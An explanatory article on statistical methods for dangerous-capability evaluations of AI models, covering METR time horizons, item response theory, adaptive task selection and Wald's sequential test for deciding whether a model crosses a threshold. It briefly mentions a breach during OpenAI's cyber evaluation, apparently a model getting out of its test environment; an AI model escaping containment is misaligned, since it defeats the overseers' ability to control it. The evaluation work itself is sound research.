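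This odd result arises because the fit penalizes each outcome by the negative logarithm of the probability that the curve gave it. A failure where the curve predicted 50% success adds a penalty of 0.7, while a failure where it predicted 99.9% success adds 6.9. A few failures on easy tasks therefore flatten the best-fitting curve, and a flatter curve also falls more slowly on the long tasks. METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours that could have pulled that end of the curve back down. If a policy had set its threshold at ten hours, failures on trivial tasks would have determined whether the model was above or below it.

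METR tried about ten other ways to fit the results, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. It compared them by cross-validation, repeatedly hiding one family of tasks and checking how well each curve predicted the model's results on that family. Hiding whole families ensures that a curve isn't tested on near-copies of the tasks used to fit it. The best predictions came from the original type of curve with one slope shared by all models. Using 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that the shared slope predicted better on 11 of 12 measures.

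If all models share one slope, METR's formula is Rasch's formula with difficulty measured by how long the task takes people. This makes it attractive for adaptive testing, because the evaluator can take the slope from earlier models and estimate only one number for the new model. She therefore needs fewer runs, and a fluke failure on an easy task can no longer flatten the new model's curve.

METR's analyst was least sure about errors in the human times. Where METR had both an estimate and measured times for the same task, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. A task that METR lists at four hours could easily take a person one hour or 16 hours. On the GPT-5 curve above, the model would have a 66% chance of succeeding at a one-hour task and a 17% chance at a 16-hour task.

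Such errors don't simply cancel out, because overestimating a task's length helps place it among the longest in the suite. The lengths of those tasks are therefore more likely to be overestimated than underestimated. A rough correction for this cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, though METR could not rule out any cut from 0% to 60%. With the shared slope, the same correction changed the horizon by only 6%, and the two methods then gave nearly the same result, 7 hours 38 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. METR cautions against relying on these numbers, but they are another point in favour of the shared slope.

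METR leaves out people's failed attempts at tasks because people often fail for irrelevant reasons. But someone who gives up after five hours has arguably shown that the task takes longer than five hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%, but changed their doubling time by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis. The stable doubling time is useful for forecasting, but it doesn't help much when comparing one model with a fixed threshold.

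An error that scales all human times by the same factor does not change the verdict if the pass mark scales with them. Suppose a panel has put its bookmark beside a particular task, and every human time turns out to be 40% too low. The correction raises that task's time and the model's horizon by the same factor. If a policy instead sets the pass mark as a number of hours, the correction raises only the model's horizon and could change the verdict. This is a reason to tie pass marks to tasks and use hours only to explain them.

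Human time can also be an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how calibrated difficulty rises with human time and found that it hardly rises at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less extra ability to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. On an eleven-rung ladder of task lengths, the rungs at 2, 4, 8, 15 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult. This flat stretch makes little difference to the horizons of the strongest models. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the relationship stays linear for tasks longer than the current ones, and a danger threshold may well fall in that range.

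### Same length, different difficulty

A scale based on length gives every two-hour task the same difficulty. METR's GPT-5 results, a mix of sure successes, sure failures and toss-ups, showed that this is false for a particular model. A model may easily complete a task that takes a person two hours of careful but routine programming, yet be unable to complete one that takes two hours of hunting for a single subtle idea.

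Progress on single tasks can be abrupt for the same reason. According to METR's analysis, Claude Opus 4.5 failed every attempt at one of METR's public machine learning tasks, while Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, solved it every time. Many tasks go from rarely solved to usually solved over a small range of ability. The time horizon curve slopes gently largely because tasks of the same length become solvable at different levels of ability.

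That is why the evaluator learns much less from repeating a task than from trying a new one. Suppose GPT-5 always solves a third of two-hour tasks, always fails another third, and solves each of the rest half the time. Its average success rate is 50%. If the evaluator runs 60 different tasks once each, her estimate of that average has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. If she runs ten tasks six times each, the standard error is 13.4 points, about what she would get from running 14 different tasks once each.

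The repeats in METR's full data are similarly redundant. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if the success curve were right and every run were independent, all of a model's runs on a task would end the same way about 60% of the time. The actual figure was 83%. Their own formula gives each task its own difficulty, but they still had to add a correlation between runs of the same model on the same task, which reduces the weight of the repeats.

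That correlation is needed because a model's first run on a task helps predict its second, even when the model's ability and the task's difficulty are known. Each model therefore has particular strengths and weaknesses that its ability score leaves out.

### One scale or several

Those strengths and weaknesses are sometimes very large, so a time horizon for software is little guide to the time horizon for other kinds of work. METR found that time horizons were roughly similar for software and mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. Newsroom America reported that in METR's November 2026 update, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged none of them useful.

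Within written tasks, though, a single scale works surprisingly well. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that this is because language models all learn first by predicting text from the Internet, so one general ability may outweigh all the others. Krsteski and Meyer fitted Rasch's formula to their 17 benchmarks, which cover areas from mathematics and web browsing to cybersecurity. When they compared a random successful run with a random failed one, the formula had given the successful run the higher probability of success 94% of the time. The formula still achieves 72% when every task is given the same difficulty, but the rise to 94% shows that one number per task captures a lot of useful information.

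For someone looking for dangerous models, the fit is weaker evidence than it seems. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of a popular test of general knowledge, points out that a formula with one ability per model cannot detect whether that ability blends separate skills. Past models have mostly improved at everything together, and skills that rise together can't be distinguished in the data. A developer could then train a model heavily on hacking, and the scale would underestimate how well it hacks, despite having worked on every earlier model.

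The remedy in item response theory is to give each model several abilities. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which each task has a weight, or loading, for each ability. With two abilities, the formula can take this form:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ − d)))

Let θ₁ be skill at writing exploits, θ₂ skill at finding a way through a network, k₁ and k₂ the task's loadings on them, and d its difficulty. Suppose one model has skills of 2 and 0, and another has 1 and 1. On a task with both loadings at 0.5 and a difficulty of 1, each model has a 50% chance of success, so a single scale built from such tasks would rate them equally. On a pure exploit task, with loadings of 1 and 0 and the same difficulty, the first model's chance rises to 73% while the second's stays at 50%. The formula is also flawed for this purpose because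 it adds the skills together, which lets one compensate for a lack of the other, whereas a real intruder who writes superb exploits but can't get near the target achieves nothing.

Estimating more abilities for each model takes more data. For the 228 tasks and 26 models that Nguyen and Fithian studied, Rasch's formula has 254 unknown numbers, and a full table of results would have 5,928 entries, or 23 for each unknown. With five abilities, there would be about 1,500 unknowns and four entries for each. Researchers who fit many abilities usually work with far larger tables. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026), for example, used the results of 4,272 models on 13,232 questions. Those were multiple-choice questions, which cost almost nothing to run, but nobody is likely to run thousands of models through simulated cyberattacks.

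Experts can reduce the number of unknowns to estimate by deciding beforehand which skills each task needs. *Beyond Scores* (2026) did this for mathematics questions and estimated 35 separate abilities for just 41 models. If each of the 228 tasks drew on only one of five skills, the number of unknowns would fall from about 1,500 to 358. However, the experts may be wrong about how a model solves a task, since it may not solve it the way a person does. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, a method for auditing which capabilities each benchmark question measures, could help catch such mistakes, but it would need enough results from dangerous capability tests.

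For now, evaluators should probably keep a separate scale for each kind of danger, with at most a few skills in each, and watch for results that don't fit. For example, a model with an ability of 1 should fail a task with a difficulty of −1 about 12% of the time. If it fails five unrelated tasks of that difficulty in a row, which should happen about once in 40,000 tries, the evaluator should stop trusting the single ability score and look for what those tasks have in common.

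## Choosing the next task

When tasks and models are on one scale, an evaluator can use each result to choose the next task. Some methods are simple enough to follow with pencil and paper, while others calculate the value of every possible run before choosing one. The simple methods need fewer assumptions but more runs.

### Bisection

Bisection (the dictionary method) needs at most four runs on the eleven-rung ladder if every result is certain. When results depend partly on chance, a single lucky success or unlucky failure makes the search permanently discard the half of the remaining rungs that contains the threshold.

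Suppose a model has a time horizon of three hours and succeeds on a task of t hours with probability 3/(3 + t). The longest rung at which it succeeds more than half the time is two hours. The search ends there only if the model succeeds at 30 minutes, fails at four hours, and succeeds at one hour and two hours. These results have probabilities of 86%, 57%, 75% and 60%, so all four occur only 22% of the time. The model fails the first run 14% of the time, and the evaluator then never tries a task longer than 15 minutes.

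One fix is to repeat each step until its result is reliable, but this takes many runs. Suppose the evaluator wants at most a 5% chance of a wrong turn, and doesn't mind mistakes about rungs where the success rate is between 40% and 60%. A formula in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) then gives about 500 runs for eleven rungs. The fixed test with six runs per rung took only 66, but it didn't guarantee this accuracy. Narrowing the tolerated range to between 45% and 55% would quadruple the number of runs.

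Much of this effort is wasted because the evaluator tests every task length equally often. A few runs are enough at lengths far from the model's limit, and only lengths near the limit, where the model succeeds about half the time, need many. The repeats would also have to use different tasks to be of much use, and few task banks have a hundred tasks of any one length.

### Staircases

Researchers in psychophysics, which studies how perception depends on physical stimuli, have long had the same problem. A listener will hear a very faint sound on some trials and miss it on others at the same volume. One standard solution is the staircase. In its simplest form, the experimenter makes the next sound fainter after every success and louder after every failure. A staircase never rules out any part of the range, so it recovers from a fluke. It hovers around the volume that the listener hears half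 the time, because steps up and down are equally likely only at that volume.

In a common variant, the experimenter makes the task harder only after two successes in a row, but easier after any failure. If the probability of success at some level is p, the next step is toward a harder level with probability p². The staircase settles where this is one half:

p² = 0.5, so p = √0.5 = 0.707

At easier levels, the chance of two successes in a row (p², where p is the success rate) is more than a half, so the staircase tends to move toward harder tasks. At harder levels it tends to move back. It settles around the level where p² is a half, which means a success rate of about 70.7%. Requiring three successes in a row would raise this to 79.4%. On the curve METR fitted to GPT-5, the two-success staircase would hover around 46-minute tasks, about a third of the model's 50% time horizon.

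A staircase requires only that harder tasks have lower success rates, so it suits an evaluator who doesn't trust any particular success curve. She still needs tasks in the right order of difficulty and several fresh ones at each level. The staircase is inefficient because each step uses only the last one or two results. Large steps give a coarse estimate of the threshold, and small ones take many runs to get from the starting point to the right region. The staircase is also slow for long tasks, because each run must finish before the next task can be chosen.

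### Using all the results

In 1983, Andrew Watson and Denis Pelli published QUEST, a method that uses all earlier results to choose the next trial. The experimenter starts with a prior for the listener's threshold and assumes that the slope of the success curve is known. After each trial, she updates the posterior and plays the next sound at the most probable threshold. An AI evaluator could choose task difficulty the same way, assuming the same slope for all models.

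That works badly if the new model's slope is unusual. Leonid Kontsevich and Christopher Tyler's psi method (1999) treats both the threshold and the slope as unknown. Before each trial, the experimenter calculates which stimulus would, on average, leave her least uncertain about both, and uses that one. In a typical test in which people chose between two options, the method needed fewer than 30 trials to estimate the threshold to within 23%, but about 300 to estimate the slope equally well. Few evaluators can do 300 runs to estimate a slope, which is another argument for sharing one.

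Trials of new cancer drugs involve a similar search for the highest dose at which severe side effects are still acceptably rare. In the traditional "3+3" design, doctors give three patients the same dose. If none has a severe reaction, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more get the same dose, and if two or more do, the dose is too high. The continual reassessment method, introduced in 1990, is closer to QUEST. Statisticians update a curve of risk against dose after each patient or small group, and the next patient gets the dose whose estimated risk is nearest a target such as 25%. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* gives an example from toxicology, the search for the dose of a substance that kills half of a population.

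Drug trials start with low doses and raise them slowly because an overdose can injure a patient, even though a dose in the middle of the range would often be more informative. An AI evaluator is freer to start with hard tasks, since a failed run usually costs only money. But she needs to know that her test environment can contain a strong model before she gives it the hardest attack tasks, as the breach during OpenAI's cyber evaluation showed.

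### How much information one run gives

The methods described so far choose tasks whose outcome is uncertain. Fisher information measures how strongly the probability of a result depends on the model's ability. An evaluator can use it to see why uncertain tasks are useful and how much information is lost by choosing others.

In the two-parameter formula, a is a task's discrimination and p is the model's chance of success. If the model's ability rises by a tiny amount, the logarithm of the probability of success rises at a rate of a(1 − p), and the logarithm of the probability of failure falls at a rate of ap. Fisher information is the average of the squares of these two rates, weighted by how often each result happens:

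p × a²(1 − p)² + (1 − p) × a²p² = a²p(1 − p)

The product p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when the model succeeds half the time. It falls to 0.09 when the model succeeds 90% of the time and to about 0.01 at 99%, so the evaluator learns little from runs on very easy tasks.

The information from independent runs adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. With a discrimination of 1, the evaluator needs 16 tasks to get a standard error of 0.5 if the model has a 50% chance of solving each one. She needs about 45 tasks if the chance is 90%, and about 400 if it is 99%.

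Discrimination matters even more than the odds, because it is squared. The table shows the information from the three imaginary hacking tasks in the previous section, for a model with an ability of 1 and one with an ability of 2.5.

| Task | Difficulty | Discrimination | Information at ability 1 | Information at ability 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a weak password | −1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
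| Exploit a known flaw | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Find an unknown flaw | 2.5 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

For the weaker model, one run of the known-flaw task gives about as much information as 20 runs of the password task. But a task with high discrimination is informative only over a narrow range of ability, and the unknown-flaw task is better for the stronger model.

Evaluators who choose tasks for their high discrimination must rely on estimates from past results, and chance often inflates the highest estimates. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by fitting the formula separately to two halves of its set of models. On two benchmarks, the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% and 38% of it in the other. With priors that pulled extreme estimates toward ordinary values, these figures rose to 68% and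 76%.

An evaluator with results from only a few earlier models might do better to use Rasch's formula, which gives every task the same discrimination, and may not lose much by doing so. In *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang et al., 2026), an adaptive test of how well coding agents find and repair security flaws, switching to Rasch's formula left 80% of the top 20 chosen tasks unchanged.

### Measuring ability or classifying a model

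How much information a task provides depends on the model's ability, which the evaluator doesn't yet know, so she has to choose an ability level at which to calculate it. If she wants to measure the model's ability, she should use her current estimate. If she only wants to know whether the model is above or below the pass mark, she should usually use the pass mark.

Suppose the model's estimated ability is 1 and the pass mark is 2.5. An evaluator would choose the known-flaw task in the table to measure the model's ability, but the unknown-flaw task to classify the model. A borderline model would solve half of the tasks at that difficulty, so it would fail six different ones in a row only 1.6% of the time. If this model fails all six, the evaluator still won't know whether its ability is 1 or −1, but she can give a verdict without knowing that.

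Using tasks at the pass mark also makes the verdict depend less on the accuracy of the difficulty scale. If the pass mark is 2.5, a precise estimate from tasks of difficulty 1 shows how far the model is below the mark only if the scale is accurate up to 2.5. Calibrated difficulties are least reliable at the top of the scale. If the pass mark is a range, the evaluator can spread her tasks across it.

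The drawback is that she learns little about how far a weak model is from the pass mark, which would help her plan the next test. She also needs tasks at the pass mark, and these may not exist. For models near the pass mark, which are the hardest to judge, the two approaches choose much the same tasks.

### Expected information gain

At the start of a test, the evaluator may have no good estimate of the model's ability, and a task that would be ideal at one ability level may be useless at another. Expected information gain solves this by averaging how informative a task would be over all the ability levels she thinks possible.

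The calculation uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a set of probabilities is the sum of −q log₂ q over each probability q. Four equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 2 bits, and certainty has an entropy of 0. Before a run, the evaluator calculates the entropy her posterior would have after a success and after a failure. She averages the two, weighted by how likely each result is. The expected information gain is the current entropy minus this average.

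Suppose a model's time horizon is equally likely to be 1, 4, 16 or 64 hours, and that a model with a horizon of h hours solves a t-hour task with probability h/(h + t). The evaluator can choose a task of any of these four lengths.

| Task | Success rate, 1-hour horizon | Success rate, 4-hour horizon | Success rate, 16-hour horizon | Success rate, 64-hour horizon | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
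| 1 hour | 50% | 80% | 94% | 98% | 0.17 bits |
| 4 hours | 20% | 50% | 80% | 94% | 0.27 bits |
| 16 hours | 6% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 0.27 bits |
| 64 hours | 2% | 6% | 20% | 50% | 0.17 bits |

For the 4-hour task, the overall chance of success is the average of its four success rates, which is 61%. A success would change the probabilities of the four horizons from 25% each to 8%, 20%, 33% and 39%, in order of length, with an entropy of 1.82 bits. A failure would change them to 51%, 32%, 13% and 4%, with an entropy of 1.58 bits. The expected entropy after the run is therefore

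0.61 × 1.82 + 0.39 × 1.58 = 1.73 bits

and the expected gain is 2 − 1.73 = 0.27 bits. The 16-hour task gives the same gain, because the example is symmetrical. The shortest and longest tasks give less, because most of the possible models would nearly always solve the 1-hour task and nearly always fail the 64-hour one.

Suppose the evaluator runs the 4-hour task and the model succeeds. She repeats the calculation with the new probabilities. The 16-hour task now has the highest expected gain, at 0.22 bits, followed by another 4-hour task at 0.20, the 64-hour task at 0.15 and the 1-hour task at 0.11. Like a staircase procedure, the method moves to a harder task after a success, but it uses all the evidence to set the size of the step. The gains are small compared with the 2 bits of uncertainty at the start, so the search isn't very short even with the best choice of tasks.

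The same method can choose tasks for deciding whether a model passes. If the pass mark is a horizon of 32 hours, only the model with the 64-hour horizon is above it, and the evaluator only needs to reduce her uncertainty about whether the model she is testing passes. At the start of the test, the 16-hour task is expected to reduce that uncertainty by 0.17 bits, the 4-hour and 64-hour tasks by 0.13 bits each, and the 1-hour task by 0.07 bits. The 16-hour task is therefore better than the 4-hour task for classifying the model, though the two are equally good for measuring it.

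### Taking cost into account

These calculations treat every run as equally expensive, but long tasks usually cost more. If we assume for simplicity that cost is proportional to how long the task takes a person, dividing each gain by the task's length gives 0.17 bits per hour for the 1-hour task, 0.07 for the 4-hour task, 0.02 for the 16-hour task and 0.003 for the 64-hour task. The 1-hour task then looks best by a wide margin, even for deciding whether the model is above the 32-hour pass mark.

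Giving a model 1-hour tasks seems an odd way to judge whether it can do 32-hour tasks, and the calculation supports it only if the assumed curve is right. On 1-hour tasks, a model with a 64-hour horizon should succeed 98.5% of the time and one with a 16-hour horizon 94.1% of the time, a difference of about four failures per hundred tasks. If 4.4% of the 1-hour tasks were broken and no model could solve them, the stronger model would also succeed only 94.1% of the time. An evaluator could then run thousands of 1-hour tasks and confidently but wrongly conclude that the stronger model had a 16-hour horizon. If the same share of 16-hour tasks were broken, the stronger model's success rate on them would fall from 80% to 76%, still far above the weaker model's 48%.

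This worry is realistic because Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks of a few minutes shifted its estimated horizon by hours. One remedy is to include uncertainty about the curve in the calculation, for instance by treating the share of broken tasks as another unknown, much as the psi method treats the slope. A cruder remedy is to reserve some of the budget for tasks near the pass mark, regardless of the calculation's result.

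*Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (Cheng and Huan, 2025) subtracts cost from information instead of dividing by it. This requires the evaluator to decide how much a bit of information is worth. If a bit is worth 100 hours of task time, the 4-hour task has a net value of 23 hours, compared with 16 for the 1-hour task and 11 for the 16-hour task. The 1-hour task has the highest net value only if a bit is worth less than about 29 hours. When a wrong verdict could leave a dangerous model without safeguards, information should be worth a lot, so subtracting cost will often favour longer tasks than dividing by it would.

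Choosing the best single run each time can also be short-sighted. In one of Cheng and Huan's examples, a moving sensor searches for the source of a contaminant, and where it measures now affects where it can measure next. Planning several steps ahead helps most in cases like this. Evaluators have a similar problem when tasks share an expensive set-up. For example, building a simulated company network could be worthwhile for ten attack tasks even if it isn't for one.

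### Trials on language models

Many papers report that adaptive tests of language models use 90% or even 99% fewer questions than full benchmarks. Most of that saving comes from the size of the benchmarks rather than from clever selection. Benchmarks with thousands of questions have more than are needed to measure one model, so even a small random sample would do fairly well. To see what adaptive selection adds, researchers need to compare it with a random sample scored with the same formula.

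Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They calibrated six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics on 102 models, then tested versions of six other models saved at many points during training. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, always chooses the question with the most Fisher information at the current estimate of the model's ability. They checked the results by using each short test to predict a model's rank on a second benchmark of the same skill. With ten random questions and plain accuracy, the predictions were off by an average of 20 places. Scoring random questions with item response theory cut the error to 14 places, and choosing the questions adaptively cut it to 10. With 500 questions, adaptive selection improved the predictions by only 0.1 places.

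Adaptive selection had a larger effect on random fluctuation between saved versions, roughly halving it even with 500 questions. It also picked fewer mislabelled questions. A random set of 100 questions from MMLU, a popular knowledge test, had 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, while an adaptive set had 0.01. Mislabelled questions tend to have low discrimination, so the method rarely picks them.

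*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes ATLAS, an adaptive test calibrated on more than 3,000 models. ATLAS picks each question at random from the five most informative, so that it doesn't rely too heavily on the same few, and stops when the ability estimate is precise enough. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, its average error on the ability scale was 0.064 with 48 questions, against 0.103 with 100 random questions. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, the advantage was smaller, with an error of 0.155 from 70 questions against 0.167 from 100 random ones.

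Li and colleagues also tested ATLAS on models newer than the ones used for calibration, which is the usual situation when testing a frontier model. On a benchmark of science questions, they calibrated it on models released before May 2024 and tested it on later ones. The average error was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random. The method still worked, but an evaluator who relied on the random-split error would be overconfident.

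In *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used 2,815 secret questions from a Chinese medical exam, with difficulties calibrated on more than 40,000 students instead of on models. Across 38 language models, the adaptive test needed an average of 37 questions. In a simulation, it reached a set precision with 58 questions, while random selection needed 89, so adaptive selection itself reduced the number of questions by about a third.

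The paper also reports that the short test ranked all 38 models in the same order as the full one. This is hard to believe, because six of the models had abilities within 0.06 of each other on the full test. With a typical error of 0.15, the short test should have put at least some of those six in a different order. The simulation is better evidence of what the method can do.

*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* extends adaptive testing to answers with graded scores, such as summaries and translations. Its method achieved a correlation of 0.75 with the true ranking, compared with 0.62 for random selection at the same cost. A fixed set of the questions that had best separated earlier models achieved 0.71 and did better than the adaptive test in four of nine comparisons.

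The fixed set did poorly on model families left out of the calibration. On one dataset, it ranked the three models tested from these families in roughly the reverse of the true order, with no sign that anything was wrong. The adaptive test's average correlation for these families was 0.76, against 0.63 for the fixed set. However, when calibration is included, the adaptive test saves resources overall only after about 70 model evaluations. A company that tests a few frontier models a year would need many years to benefit, unless it already had results from earlier models.

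These tests mostly used single questions, but the approach also works for agents. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) tried it on a benchmark of 500 coding tasks, using stored results. An agent's raw success rate on 25 random tasks differed from its rate on all 500 by an average of 7.0 percentage points. Accounting for the tasks' difficulty in the scoring cut the error to 4.8 points, and choosing the tasks adaptively cut it to 3.2. As with Fluid Benchmarking, the scoring formula helped at least as much as the choice of tasks.

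Evaluators can save a few more runs by starting with a good estimate of the agent's ability. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicted the ability of new coding agents from earlier results for their model and their scaffold. These predictions, made before the agents had attempted any tasks, were about as accurate as estimates from ten random tasks.

### When random selection catches up

Adaptive selection helps most in very short tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared adaptive and random selection on eight benchmarks of refusal, truthfulness and similar behaviour. On three of them, ten adaptive questions gave 18–34% less error than ten random ones. With 50 questions, random selection was as good or better on five of the eight. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. They suggest that some benchmarks have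 only a few highly discriminating questions, which an adaptive test uses up at the start, while a larger random sample includes many of them by chance.

Adaptive selection can even perform worse than random selection. Spagliardi and colleagues also tried SafetyBench, which has 11,435 multiple-choice questions about safety. Random selection reproduced the full ranking with a correlation of 0.90 after about 556 questions, while the adaptive test had reached only 0.82 after 3,000. Each trial had only 19 models for calibration, so unreliable estimates of difficulty and discrimination may have led the test to select the wrong questions.

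A random sample also gives a score that anyone can understand. An adaptive test picks tasks that the model has about an even chance of solving, so strong and weak models can both end up with success rates near 50%, which makes the raw rate almost meaningless. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, warns that adaptive subsets may stop representing the full benchmark, so reliable scores depend on a suitable correction. An evaluator who loses confidence in her scale can still use the success rate from a random sample.

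### Trials closer to dangerous capabilities

Two of the trials involve skills that matter for severe harm. Luo and colleagues' SecProbe uses 353 tasks in which an agent must find and repair several security flaws in a program without breaking it. Finding flaws is also part of an attack, but SecProbe doesn't test whether the agent can exploit them. The researchers calibrated the tasks on six models and tested three others, each with two scaffolds. The adaptive test reached the target precision after 140 tasks, while random selection took 181 and a fixed order took 194.

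The other trial used WMDP-Bio, one of Spagliardi and colleagues' six benchmarks. Its multiple-choice questions cover biology that could be relevant to bioweapons, so it resembles the knowledge tests that companies use to rule out danger. An adaptive test of 78 questions ranked ten models with a correlation of 0.90 to the full ranking, compared with 0.86 for a random sample of the same size.

The table compares the savings in five of the trials.

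| Trial | Length of adaptive test | Saving compared with the full set | Comparison with random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, simulated medical exam | 58 questions | 98% | 35% fewer questions for the same precision |
| Li and colleagues, HellaSwag (common sense) | 41 questions | 99% | Error of 0.157, against 0.240 with 100 random questions |
| *Model or Scaffold?*, coding tasks | 25 tasks | 95% | Correlation with full results of 0.98, against 0.95 |
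| Luo and colleagues, security repair | 140 tasks | 60% | 23% fewer tasks for the same precision |
| Spagliardi and colleagues, WMDP-Bio | 78 questions | 94% | Rank correlation of 0.90, against 0.86 |

An evaluator planning a cyber test should probably expect a saving closer to SecProbe's 23% than to the 98% or 99% from large question sets, because cyber tasks are expensive and scarce, and no evaluator starts with thousands to choose from. A 23% saving would still be valuable when each run costs hundreds of dollars. The largest percentage savings are on multiple-choice questions that cost almost nothing to run.

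For dangerous capabilities, a lack of suitable tasks may be a bigger problem than choosing among them. Hofmann and colleagues point out that if a model is stronger than any in the calibration data, an adaptive test will quickly move to questions that no earlier model solved. The relative difficulty of those questions is unknown. SecProbe is designed to fill such gaps by using AI agents to write new tasks of roughly the required difficulty. Starting from the same 150 tasks, it needed 244 in total to cover the range of abilities to a set standard, compared with 328 when the agents wrote tasks at random. Evaluators might use a similar method to add tasks near a pass mark, but they would have to check each new task's difficulty, since the agents only aim for a predicted difficulty.

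Both trials measured how well a short test reproduced the ability estimates or the ranking from a longer one. Neither set a pass mark, and a short test can rank models almost perfectly but still put several on the wrong side of a pass mark. Evaluators could study this with results they already have. They would choose a pass mark on an existing set of attack tasks, replay the stored runs in the order an adaptive test would have chosen, and count how often a model passed on the short test but failed on the full set, or the reverse.

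## Deciding which side of the threshold a model is on, and when to stop

Evaluators need a rule for when to end a short test and what to conclude from it before they can check its results against those of a full test. One success is enough to show that a model can do a task, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out, but evaluators need to see many failures before they can conclude that a model is below the threshold.

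### What a string of failures proves

If a model succeeds at a certain kind of attack in 5% of its attempts, it has a 4.8% chance (0.95 to the power of 59) of failing 59 times in a row. An evaluator who sees 59 straight failures can therefore exclude a success rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. To exclude a rate of 1%, she needs 299. For any success rate p, the number of failures she needs is

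n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For small rates, this is roughly 3/p. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the same shortcut to surgeons. If a surgeon has done 50 operations without a particular complication, the complication's true rate could still be as high as 3/50, or 6%.

Failure on a small set of tasks doesn't rule out a low success rate. Gemini 3 Pro failed all 13 of the hard challenges in Google DeepMind's second cyber benchmark. If we count those as 13 independent runs, they rule out only success rates above about 21%. Much lower rates can matter, because an attacker can often try again. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts.

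An evaluator who uses a posterior also has to choose a prior, and that choice matters a lot after a string of failures. If she starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, she needs 58 straight failures to bring the probability that the model's success rate exceeds 5% down to 5%. She needs only about 38 with the Jeffreys prior, another standard way to express ignorance, which puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that such priors can lead to conflicting conclusions, and recommends building a prior from what is known. For an AI model, that could include its predecessor's results.

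### Wald's test, step by step

Committing to 59 runs in advance is wasteful if the model succeeds on the first three. During the Second World War, a US Navy captain made a similar complaint about ordnance tests, saying that an experienced officer could often see after a few hundred rounds that the other thousands were unnecessary. The problem reached the statistician Abraham Wald, who solved it with the sequential probability ratio test. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) sets out the method, which factories soon used for quality control.

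Before the first run, the evaluator chooses four numbers. Two are success rates on either side of the pass mark, one clearly dangerous and one clearly safe. The other two are the highest chances of a missed crossing and of a false alarm that she will accept. Suppose she chooses a dangerous rate of 20%, a safe rate of 5%, a 1% chance of a missed crossing and a 10% chance of a false alarm. The test then works as follows:

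1. Start with a ratio of 1. The ratio measures how much better the dangerous rate explains the results than the safe rate does.
2. After each success, multiply the ratio by 0.20/0.05 = 4.
3. After each failure, multiply it by 0.80/0.95 = 0.84.
4. If the ratio reaches (1 − 0.01)/0.10 = 9.9, stop and declare the model above the threshold.
5. If the ratio falls to 0.01/(1 − 0.10) = 0.011, stop and declare it below.
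6. Otherwise, do another run.

If the model succeeds on its first two runs, the ratio is 16 and the test ends with a verdict of "above". If it fails every run, the ratio falls below 0.011 on the 27th run and the test ends with a verdict of "below". The table shows when the test ends for other results.

| Successes so far | Declare above if the latest success came by run | Declare below if there are no more successes by run |
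|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 27 |
| 1 | – | 36 |
| 2 | 4 | 45 |
| 3 | 13 | 54 |
| 4 | 22 | 63 |

For example, if the model's first two successes come on runs 2 and 6, the ratio is about 8 and testing continues. A third success by run 13 would place the model above the threshold, and no third success by run 45 would place it below.

A success outweighs about eight failures, because successes are unusual even for a dangerous model. The evaluator is also ten times as willing to accept a false alarm as a missed crossing, so she needs less evidence to declare a model above the threshold than below it.

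Wald's formulas for the two limits are approximate because the ratio jumps past the limits instead of landing on them. In this example, errors are rarer than the evaluator allowed, at about 0.9% for missed crossings and 6% for false alarms. The test takes about 45 runs on average if the model's true success rate is 5%, and about 20 if it is 20%. A test with a fixed number of runs would need 62 to keep both error rates within what the evaluator allowed, and would declare the model above the threshold if at least six runs succeeded. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer runs on average at either of the two chosen success rates.

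That guarantee doesn't cover rates between the two. A model that succeeds 11% of the time would need more than 50 runs on average, and the verdict would be "above" about 60% of the time. That is acceptable only if the evaluator doesn't mind which verdict such a model gets. Narrowing the gap between the two rates takes more runs. With a safe rate of 10% and a dangerous rate of 15%, the evaluator would need 79 straight failures to reach a verdict of "below", and a model at the safe rate would take about 350 runs on average.

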